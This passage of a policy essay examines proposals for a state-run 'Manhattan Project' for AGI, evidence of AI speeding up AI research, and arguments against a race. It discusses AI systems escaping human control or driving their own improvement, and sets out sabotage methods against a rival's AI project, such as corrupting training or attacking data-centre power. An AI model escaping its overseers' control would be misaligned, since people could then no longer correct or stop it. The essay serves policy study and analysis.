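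Aschenbrenner argues in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* that AI would then speed up its own development. An AI researcher reads papers, thinks of experiments, runs them on a computer and interprets the results, so a model could do the job without a body or a laboratory. A leading company has a few hundred such researchers. Aschenbrenner calculates that it could run AI models equivalent to 100 million of them, and he expects these models to make ten years of progress in algorithms in a year or less. On his trend line, that would make the algorithms at least 100,000 times as efficient. AGI would probably become superintelligence soon afterwards, perhaps within a year.

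This estimate already allows for a lot of waste, since he assumes that about a million times as much research effort would bring only a tenfold speed-up. The main reason is that all those copies would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments. He thinks they could still get ten times as much out of the chips by making fewer mistakes, testing ideas at small scale and guessing better which experiments are worth running. He also concedes that the last part of a researcher's job could be hard to automate. If AI did 70 per cent of the work, the people doing the other 30 per cent would limit how fast research could go. He expects this to cause a delay of a couple of years.

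Perhaps the most compelling counterargument he had heard came from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why, if extra researchers are so valuable, the tens of thousands in universities contribute so little to progress at the leading companies.

The process might not keep going, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If each doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, every round of improvement produces enough extra AI labour to make the next round faster. If it less than doubles the efficiency, the rounds get slower and the burst fades. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from the available evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

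The third step in Aschenbrenner's argument is that even a lead of months could decide a war. He compares AGI to the atomic bomb and superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was about a thousand times as powerful and arrived only seven years later. He thinks the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.

The hydrogen bomb is an awkward example because the United States tested one in 1952, the Soviet Union followed within three years, and the American lead wasn't decisive. Aschenbrenner could answer that a hydrogen bomb doesn't help anyone design the next one, whereas a country with better AI researchers would keep pulling ahead. But that answer makes the third step of his argument depend heavily on the second.

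Another argument for a government project is the risk of theft. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading companies treated security as "an afterthought". He doubts that any private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. A company would need the government's help to vet and monitor staff, move them into secure rooms and guard the data centres. He thinks the security problem alone is nearly enough to make a government project necessary.

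His other main reason, given in the chapter *The Project*, is that such power should not be left with "a random CEO". He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in final command of the nuclear arsenal. He notes that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have a much longer record than the special governance structures of AI companies, which collapsed the first time they came under pressure. He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days.

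Aschenbrenner insists his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he is predicting a government project and not necessarily asking for one, though his essay makes both kinds of claim.

| Claim | Kind | Date he gives |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do an AI researcher's job | Forecast | By 2027 |
| AI makes ten years of progress in one | Forecast | 2028 or 2029 |
| Superintelligence makes the US arsenal obsolete | Forecast | By the early 2030s |
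| Companies cannot protect their secrets from China | Judgement about 2024 | Already true |
| The government takes over | Forecast | Late 2026 to 2028 |
| The government should start early and tell Congress | Recommendation | |
| Democracies should pool their efforts and share the benefits | Recommendation | |

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government takeover, The Project, will come true only if officials find the arguments about theft, command and safety persuasive and decide that a takeover is the right response. His evidence that they will is partly historical. Washington gave Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his early research and ignored Britain's findings about the bomb for months before committing to build one. In early 2020 politicians dismissed the coronavirus, and within weeks Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 per cent of the country's output.

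Both cases show that the government can ignore a danger and then spend enormous sums responding to it, but not that it will take over an industry. In the pandemic, it paid drug companies for vaccines and left them in charge of their laboratories.

Aschenbrenner doesn't necessarily expect "literal nationalization". He suggests that AI companies, cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture, or that the companies might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The companies would merge their efforts "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. In a footnote he admits that this arrangement would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, since private companies may make parts of nuclear weapons but never possess a finished one. Once the danger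 had passed, companies would develop civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

The forecast is hard to test because The Project could take a range of forms. It is a safe prediction if a large defence contract counts, but a bold one if The Project requires a merged laboratory under government command.

### Evidence from the AI companies

In 2024 the idea that AI would speed up AI research was mostly extrapolation. There is now some direct evidence.

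Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating the question at Anthropic. The team studied data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

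The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to the rest of a researcher's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster.

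Aschenbrenner forecast that AI would compress ten years of progress into one. Twice the earlier pace compresses it only into five, but he didn't expect the full speedup before 2028, so a doubling in 2026 is roughly on schedule. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts AI that fully drives its own improvement less than a year away, though he adds that the estimates could be wrong.

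In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

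In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its AI agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that staff had given them and that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46 per cent in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Aschenbrenner had worried about this unevenness, writing that the unautomated part of the job would determine the overall pace. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

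Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of the changes, and the company's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, sounded less sure a month later, when he called AI's contribution to building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

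Aschenbrenner's first premise looks much stronger than it did when he wrote it, although nobody has observed anything close to a tenfold speed-up. The differences between companies also bear on his claim about leads, because one developer could pull away from the others if AI is accelerating research more at Anthropic than elsewhere. METR's lower figure for the industry would fit that. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it is already trying to keep competitors from learning how it speeds up research, but it may not be able to keep the same information from a foreign intelligence service.

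### The commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI as the first of its 32 recommendations. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report.

They wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund those contracts. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that puts government orders ahead of a supplier's other business. This part of the recommendation most resembles what Groves did when he won a similar privilege for the bomb project in September 1942.

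Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who says he proposed the programme, told Axios (2025) that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The commission did not ask for a government laboratory or for anyone to take over the AI companies. Kuiken argued that the Manhattan Project and Apollo were also contracts with industry. DuPont and Tennessee Eastman did do much of the work on the Manhattan Project, but Groves decided what they would build, and the government paid for the plants and owned the product.

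The commission also defined its goal inconsistently. It described AGI as AI that is "as good as or better than human capabilities" in every cognitive field, but added in the same sentence that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. An AI that only equalled people would meet the first half of the definition and fail the second. Groves's engineers would know they had succeeded when a bomb went off, but the commission gave Congress no comparable way to tell whether an AGI programme had succeeded.

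It offered little evidence that China was trying to get there first. The full report mentions AGI only a handful of times in almost 800 pages, always in passages recommending the American programme. It also refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as a "closed model". The commissioners received classified briefings, so they could have known more than they published. But Kuiken's explanation suggests that they were acting on an assumption. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had moved ahead.

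This is a serious argument for acting under uncertainty, much like Szilard's case for the bomb in 1939. It does not establish that a race is under way, yet commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters on the day the report came out that "China is racing towards AGI".

Helberg was also a senior adviser to Karp at Palantir, a company that stood to benefit from more government spending on AI. That is a reason to treat his claim with care, but it doesn't explain the recommendation, which Kuiken proposed and eleven other commissioners approved along with the rest of the report.

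When Axios asked Kuiken whether people might lose control of AGI, he acknowledged that there would be "risks along the way" but mainly answered that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. That preference did not address whether any government could control AGI.

In February 2025, Axios reported that Congress was largely occupied with a budget bill. The commissioners were still promoting their report and expected recent advances by the Chinese company DeepSeek to help their case for tighter export controls. Two years after the recommendation, Congress has not created the programme.

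### A role for the Army

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, a proposal modelled on the Army's part in the original project. Major General Jake Kwon, the Army's director of strategic operations, wrote it with Benjamin Jensen, who runs CSIS's Futures Lab. They point out that the Army built and protected the sites, which allowed the scientists to do their work.

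They propose three jobs for the Army now. Engineers from the Army Reserve and National Guard could help build data centres and power plants during short surges. Teams of counterintelligence agents, cyber specialists and data scientists could help companies keep spies out. The Army could also train people to use AI and to do the welding and wiring that data centres need.

Kwon and Jensen describe the commission's proposal as "a centralized, state-led effort", which makes it sound closer to the Manhattan Project than it was. Their own plan is even less centralised, and they don't propose that the Army run the research. They argue that AI depends on known mathematics, better data and access to chips, so it needs a large network of companies more than secluded groups of scientists.

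The construction work has the strongest historical precedent but may be the least useful part. Groves had to organise building on a scale that no company would have attempted alone. AI companies are already building on a huge scale, and Kwon and Jensen themselves cite xAI's data centres around Memphis. The security teams would meet a need that Aschenbrenner and many others think the companies cannot meet themselves. They would also face a problem that Groves's counterintelligence chief did not, because Kwon and Jensen want them to protect secrets while managing how adversaries perceive the effort, to avoid speeding up an arms race.

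Perhaps unsurprisingly, a serving general and his co-author conclude that AI is "a quintessentially Army problem to solve". Still, their proposal is useful because it separates security from control, so the government could guard an AI company without taking it over.

### Whether the state needs to own AI

Even if Aschenbrenner is right about how powerful AI will become, the government might still leave it in private hands. Tank factories run on electricity, and an army without it would lose to one that had it, but no country needed a Manhattan Project to secure it. The same is true of steel and computing. Governments mostly buy these things from companies that sell to everyone, and keep secret only the last few steps that turn them into weapons, so a foreign engineer can know everything about power stations without knowing how to build a stealth bomber.

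AI seems to fit this pattern. It is an input to thousands of products, and a general model needs specific data, tools and instructions before it can do a particular military job. The Pentagon can keep those secret without owning the model. Maven works roughly this way, with Palantir supplying the software and the military supplying the targets. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversaw nearly the whole chain of production and was the only customer. They are therefore probably a poor starting point for forecasting what will happen to a powerful new technology.

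Aschenbrenner thinks AGI will turn out to be "more like nukes than the internet", and notes that nuclear technology had civilian uses too. A stronger reply would be that a superintelligent model, unlike electricity, might be able to work out how to build a bomber. A model can also be copied onto a hard drive, which a power grid cannot, and a thief who had copied it could ask it for any missing steps. Keeping the last steps secret would therefore protect less and less as models improved.

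The disagreement is therefore about how much of AI's military value lies in the general model rather than in what people build around it. Today a great deal seems to lie in the latter. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the few-hour research tasks its own staff give them, even though the company knows how to use them better than anyone who stole them would. If models come to do such work reliably, more of the value will lie in the model itself, which will strengthen Aschenbrenner's view.

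But Aschenbrenner's reply supports protecting the models more than owning them. A government could set security rules and provide guards while the companies stayed in charge, much as Kwon and Jensen suggest. To justify a government takeover, he needs his argument about command, which would apply even if there were no spying.

### The Genesis Mission

Chris Wright, Trump's energy secretary, began calling AI "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. He had some claim to the name because his department descends from the Atomic Energy Commission and oversees national laboratories that began as Manhattan Project sites, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. In July he linked the project to a revival of nuclear power, which would supply its electricity.

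On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up scientific research with AI. He called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Trump put his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, in overall charge and told the Department of Energy to carry out the mission. The order lists six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors.

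The central element is the American Science and Security Platform, a computing system meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with commercial cloud services and with scientific data the government has collected over decades. Researchers would use the data to train models for particular sciences. They would also build AI agents that suggest and test hypotheses, in some cases by running automated experiments. Hendrix notes a resemblance to FASST, a programme the Energy Department started under President Biden in 2024, which was also meant to coordinate the laboratories' computers and combine their data.

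The Department of Energy aims to double the productivity and impact of American science within ten years. Its *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions after the first year, and a new supercomputer called Lux. The number of scientific challenges has grown from 26 to 33. One project, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, is supposed to simulate up to a billion situations on the electricity grid in 24 hours.

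The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists twelve larger awards that share $159 million, or about $13 million each. They include a digital copy of a fusion machine, an expanded database of RNA structures and chips that can survive in space.

The department now writes "Super Intelligence" where most people would write AI, and calls Lux a Super Intelligence supercomputer. None of the projects it gives as examples is an attempt to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

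The companies that might build AGI are partners in the Genesis Mission. CAFE, a legal commentary site, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, and notes that the order left the terms for owning and commercialising the results to be settled later. A consortium of companies, universities and other bodies has grown from about 40 members in July 2026 to about 70. Industry has promised $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and similar help, according to Wilkinson (2026), *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

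### How much of the money is new

In July 2026, Kratsios announced the largest figure, more than $5 billion in commitments from federal agencies. NASA (2026) announced the same day that it was joining the mission. By then the mission had selected 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Wilkinson counts around 15 agencies behind the pledges, while the Energy Department now says 20 are taking part.

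Only Congress can add to the federal budget, so an agency's pledge brings no new money. Trump's order made the mission "subject to available appropriations", which means agencies have to support it with money that Congress has already given them or may give them later. The White House requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request.

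| Money for Genesis and related work | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges by federal agencies | More than $5 billion | To come from the agencies' own budgets |
| Contributions from industry | $2.5 billion | Computing, model access and other help |
| White House request for the AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers |
| Senate draft for three Energy Department offices | Up to $467.8 million | Not law |
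| Energy Department call for proposals, March 2026 | $293 million | Drew more than 5,000 submissions |

These amounts partly overlap, so they cannot be added together. The Senate figure is a ceiling on what three offices could spend on Genesis, so it may not all be extra money. The department and its laboratories are operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.

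Little, if any, of the $5 billion is demonstrably new. Some of it may be research that the agencies would have paid for anyway, under a new name, and the rest has to come at the expense of something else. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). But he told Wilkinson, "We are limited by funding," and described winning over Congress as his highest priority.

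The industry contribution is more likely to count as new resources, but its value depends on how one prices access to a model. It also reverses the commission's plan, which was for the government to pay the leading AI companies to reach AGI. Under Genesis, the companies are giving the government some of their services while continuing to pursue AGI with their own money.

Genesis spreads far less money across hundreds of institutions than the Manhattan Project spent on one product. This is a sensible way to support science, but it makes the comparison between the two strange. The Congressional Research Service's objections to a Manhattan Project for energy apply even more strongly to Genesis, which has 33 challenges and covers energy as only one of its subjects.

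The Pentagon is much closer to a wartime programme in funding. Its 2027 request for AI and joint command and control is almost fifty times what the White House sought for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. But that money, too, would mostly buy things for the military to use, and would not put the government in charge of frontier AI.

Aschenbrenner's forecast has not failed yet, because he gave The Project until 2028 to begin. If it begins, it will need trillions of dollars from Congress, which has just refused to provide $1.2 billion.

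## The case against a race, from people who accept the nuclear comparison

Some opponents of an AI Manhattan Project agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and oppose rushing to build it for that reason. They argue that if one country could use it to overpower all the others, the others would have every reason to stop that country before it finished. Even if the country did finish, it might not be able to control what it had built.

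### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known version of this argument. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. Eric Schmidt ran Google for a decade. When the paper was published, Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and also sells to the Pentagon.

They object that advocates of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence assume China and Russia would not try to stop it. Those countries would be permanently at America's mercy if the project succeeded, and everyone might die if the Americans lost control of their system. Either way, a rival government would have more to gain from sabotaging the project than from waiting for it to finish.

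The paper describes several ways to sabotage a rival's AI project, in rising order of severity. Spies would first find out what the project was doing. Insiders or hackers could then quietly corrupt the training so that the model performed worse than expected, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, a government could openly attack the computers that control a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station. Missile strikes on data centres come later still, though the paper says they would probably be unnecessary. A government could also threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

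A country that expects all this has little reason to seek dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. They say MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers and could delay superintelligence without a treaty.

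*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in Time, asks Americans to imagine that China is about to build superintelligence and to consider how Washington would respond. Its authors deny that they are advocating attacks, but they want governments to prepare for sabotage. They advise developing the necessary cyberattacks, agreeing on what would provoke them, building the largest data centres far from cities and leaving ordinary commercial AI alone.

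MAIM can work only if rivals can see a dangerous project in time, damage it and convince its owners that they would. All three conditions are open to doubt.

Large data centres are easy to see from space, but satellite images don't show what the chips inside are doing. METR could make only a rough estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, even with access to the company's internal data. A foreign intelligence service would have to steal such data and recognise the start of runaway self-improvement inside a company that also sells AI to the public, possibly from the same data centres.

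Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep the models from terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want developers to guard their models closely, so one part of their strategy works against another. They could reply that a major intelligence service can get past defences that would stop a criminal gang. That is probably true, but nobody knows how wide the gap is, and companies are trying to close it.

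Data centres above ground are also easy to damage. Hendrycks and his co-authors concluded that burying them would add years and enormous costs, and that hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. But the targets would become harder to find if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips. Destroying a data centre also doesn't destroy copies of the model kept elsewhere, so a rival might have to attack repeatedly.

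History gives most reason to doubt MAIM's threat to sabotage a rival's AI project. Governments have attacked weaker countries' nuclear programmes, as Israel did when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, but the United States did neither. These are the closest precedents for a contest between great powers, and in both the stronger country let the weaker one build the bomb. Defenders of MAIM can answer that the United States could still deter a nuclear-armed China, whereas superintelligence might end deterrence, and that corrupting a training run is much less risky than bombing a reactor.

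MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction because it requires a government to attack first, in the belief that an unfinished project is about to become dangerous. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack, and a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. A government following MAIM could start a war over a harmless system by acting too early, but if it waits too long, it may be unable to do anything.

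Michael Mazarr is a political scientist at RAND, a research organisation that did much of the early thinking about nuclear deterrence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes mutual restraint, assurances between the rivals, and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A country confident that it could survive a rival's AI would have less reason to attack it, though resilience would help little if superintelligence really gave one side a decisive advantage.

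Schmidt and Wang's backgrounds don't explain the argument well, since a crash programme would presumably bring a great deal of money to companies like Scale AI. But the strategy would leave commercial AI largely alone, and it calls for more American chip factories and a secure supply of drones. The authors oppose a bid for superintelligence but are comfortable with military competition in AI.

### The Manhattan Trap

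In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford University make a more general argument against racing. They accept the assumptions that make a race attractive and ask what else those assumptions imply.

One assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, the AI would have to improve too quickly for other countries to catch up and be able to prevent a nuclear power from retaliating. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally, putting their own survival first. Without this second assumption, neither China nor the United States would have a reason to race.

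From these assumptions, Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers.

The most immediate danger is war. A rational Chinese government would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might prefer the risks of a limited attack to certain defeat. The United States could avoid this if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could also try to hide the project, but it would have to hide the data centres, the electricity use and the researchers. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be very close and the Americans would have no time to spare for safety.

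Espionage makes the problem worse. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the American project speeds up the Chinese one, as the Manhattan Project sped up the Soviet bomb program. If American security is good enough to stop them, force is China's only remaining option.

Another danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman don't say how likely this is, only that it is more likely if the racers' assumptions are right. A system that could defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's too. And since the advantage is decisive only if the AI improves very quickly, its makers would have little time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

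Even a controllable superintelligence would be dangerous to a democracy, because the few people in command of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. Aschenbrenner uses a similar worry to argue that the government should be in charge instead of a chief executive. Katzke and Futerman answer that a president or a project director with such power would be dangerous too, and that a hurried, secret programme is a bad way to design safeguards against either.

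The argument works well against anyone who holds both assumptions, as Aschenbrenner does. It doesn't apply to Karp, whose case for AI weapons doesn't depend on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to superintelligence from an effort to keep a general technological lead. Their argument about war is also weaker than their argument about control, because they show that China would have a motive to attack, but China would also have to risk nuclear war over a system that might never work.

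Even if racing is dangerous, each side might feel it has no choice. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma: whatever the other side does, you do better by racing, so both race and both end up worse off. Katzke and Futerman say the situation is really a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs, which look like this with the United States and China as the players:

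| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

(Read in the usual order, the table in their paper gives the 2 to the country that holds back, but their explanation requires it to go to the one that races.)

With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will too. In general, if *R* is the payoff from mutual restraint, *T* from racing alone, *S* from being left behind and *P* from a race between both, the chance has to exceed

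(*P* − *S*) / [(*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)].

Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still allow cooperation. But they score being left behind (*S*) only one point below a race, although they also say that a government would regard being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If *S* is −90 instead of 0 and nothing else changes, the United States needs to be 92 per cent sure that China will cooperate. If a race is also scored at −80, it needs to be 56 per cent sure. The trust required depends almost entirely on the relative scores of the outcomes, which the theory can't determine.

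An example in the same paper also suggests that inspections would have to meet a demanding standard. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. By the same arithmetic, it would stop only if it thought the chance of China building one was below 10 per cent, so inspectors would have to make it more than 90 per cent confident that China would not.

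The trust dilemma also turns back into a prisoner's dilemma if a government prefers winning alone to mutual restraint, as it might well do if it felt sure it could control superintelligence. The argument therefore depends heavily on the danger of losing control, which Katzke and Futerman don't estimate.

Later work reaches similar conclusions. According to a RAND newsletter, one of RAND's studies found that the United States and China could face a prisoner's dilemma, with each afraid that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its makers didn't intend) to a model of the race, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues,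 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections partly because of research on arms control. Treaties work best when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology, and when inspections don't expose a country's other secrets. AI in general meets neither condition. They think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need exceptionally large data centres and the rest of the economy wouldn't yet depend on it. That seems less likely now, because the companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to the public and use their best models to do research on the next ones. An inspector would have to tell a forbidden project from an ordinary product launch. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that control would become harder if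 developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

### The Baruch Plan

Within a year of Hiroshima, governments tried to prevent a nuclear arms race by agreement. In January 1946 the United Nations created a commission to work out how to control atomic energy. That March a group of American advisers, including Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority should take over the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. They didn't believe inspectors could catch cheats if each country ran its own plants. If the authority alone were allowed to run them, the existence of any other plant would show that someone was breaking the rules.

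President Harry Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the commission on 14 June. Baruch had added punishments for countries that broke the agreement, and insisted that no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs on a fleet of ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

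The commission approved the plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition then blocked it in the Security Council.

The United States had a nuclear monopoly and offered to give it up, but Stalin, who had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, preferred to catch up. Supporters of a race can take this as evidence that agreements fail when they matter most. This failure is also awkward for Katzke and Futerman because nuclear technology was about as easy to control as they could wish. Separation plants were huge, and no civilian industry depended on them.

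Opponents of a race can reply that the offer was lopsided. It asked the Soviet Union to stop work and let foreigners inspect its territory, while the Americans kept their bombs for an unspecified time and their knowledge permanently. Inspections would also have exposed a secretive and weaker country, and arms-control researchers expect that kind of exposure to make a treaty fail. The obvious lesson is to negotiate before anyone has the weapon, and nobody has superintelligence yet.

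Stalin might have refused any offer, so the failure doesn't show whether a fairer one would have worked. But a shared fear of the bomb wasn't enough to produce an agreement, even straight after two cities had been destroyed. Katzke and Futerman accept that political will is a bigger obstacle than verification. MAIM is meant to avoid this obstacle by doing without a treaty, but the rivals would still need to agree on which projects they could tolerate.

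### Seven ways for a national programme to fail

Barnett and Scher think the United States will probably start a national programme anyway. They list seven ways it could fail, roughly in the order they might occur.

| Failure | An example |
|---|---|
| The American lead is too small | China overtakes the United States |
| Dangerous capabilities spread | Terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon |
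| War | Russia threatens nuclear war to stop AI from rapidly improving itself |
| Technical limits | The work needs more computing power than the country has |
| Misalignment | Developers rush and lose control of their AI |
| No decisive advantage | Superintelligence can't prevent a nuclear counterattack |
| Bad government | Someone uses the AI to seize power |

A long list of possible failures can make any project look hopeless. If these seven were independent, and the programme had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each, it would have slightly less than an even chance of avoiding them all. But they aren't independent, because an AI that runs into technical limits is unlikely to escape human control, and Russia has less reason to threaten war over one that can't overcome nuclear deterrence. Barnett and Scher don't estimate how likely any of the failures is.

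Groves could guard against technical failure by pursuing several methods at once. A government could do the same with an AI programme, but a backup project couldn't make up for a war or an uncontrollable AI.

Barnett and Scher also compare a national programme with the present arrangement, in which companies develop AI with little government interference. They rate the risk of losing control as high in both cases. They judge a national programme worse on the risks of war and a permanent bad regime, but better on misuse, because the government could keep dangerous models away from terrorists. These ratings are judgements, but someone who accepts them and worries most about terrorism could reasonably prefer a national programme to the present arrangement.

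They would prefer an "off switch", meaning the laws, technology and institutions that would let countries jointly stop dangerous AI work. They want the world to build it now and later use it for a halt that could last decades. A national programme might even help, since it would leave fewer developers to persuade. If the government does start one, they hope it will notice the danger and turn the programme into one to enforce a halt.

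In 2026, RAND researchers recommended a strategy called "Freedom of Action", which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. The United States would spend money now so that it could choose between very different policies later. It would study AI safety, learn to monitor computing power at home and abroad, and develop ways to check whether other countries were complying with an agreement. It would also modernise its security agencies and prepare the public and emergency services for disruption.

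The researchers set out seven policies that the government might eventually need. One is American dominance, which is close to Aschenbrenner's idea, and another is to develop superintelligence jointly with China. Others include a verified global moratorium and a version of deterrence in which the United States stops its own most advanced work and, if necessary, destroys foreign programmes. If everything else failed, the government would build self-sufficient settlements, hardened against AI, so that some people survived with control over their own lives.

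The best policy depends on questions that nobody can yet answer, including how close the danger is, whether people can live safely alongside advanced AI, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether rivals can agree to hold back. If they can't agree, it also depends on whether anyone could stop them by force.

Waiting for answers makes sense only while the choices remain open. An agreement with China might become harder to reach as companies get closer to superintelligence, so a government that prepares for every policy but chooses none could lose the chance to choose. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks American policy is already mostly acceleration, and compares it to upgrading a car's engine while spending nothing on brakes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, proposes making the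 country better able to withstand whatever happens, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

### Pacing

On 30 November 2026, leaders of two of the companies in the race called for limits on it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman quote this passage as an example of the case for racing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But he now thinks developers need to slow down enough to do the work safely.

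He proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models and submit to tests and audits. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of the most advanced work more generally. He wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports.

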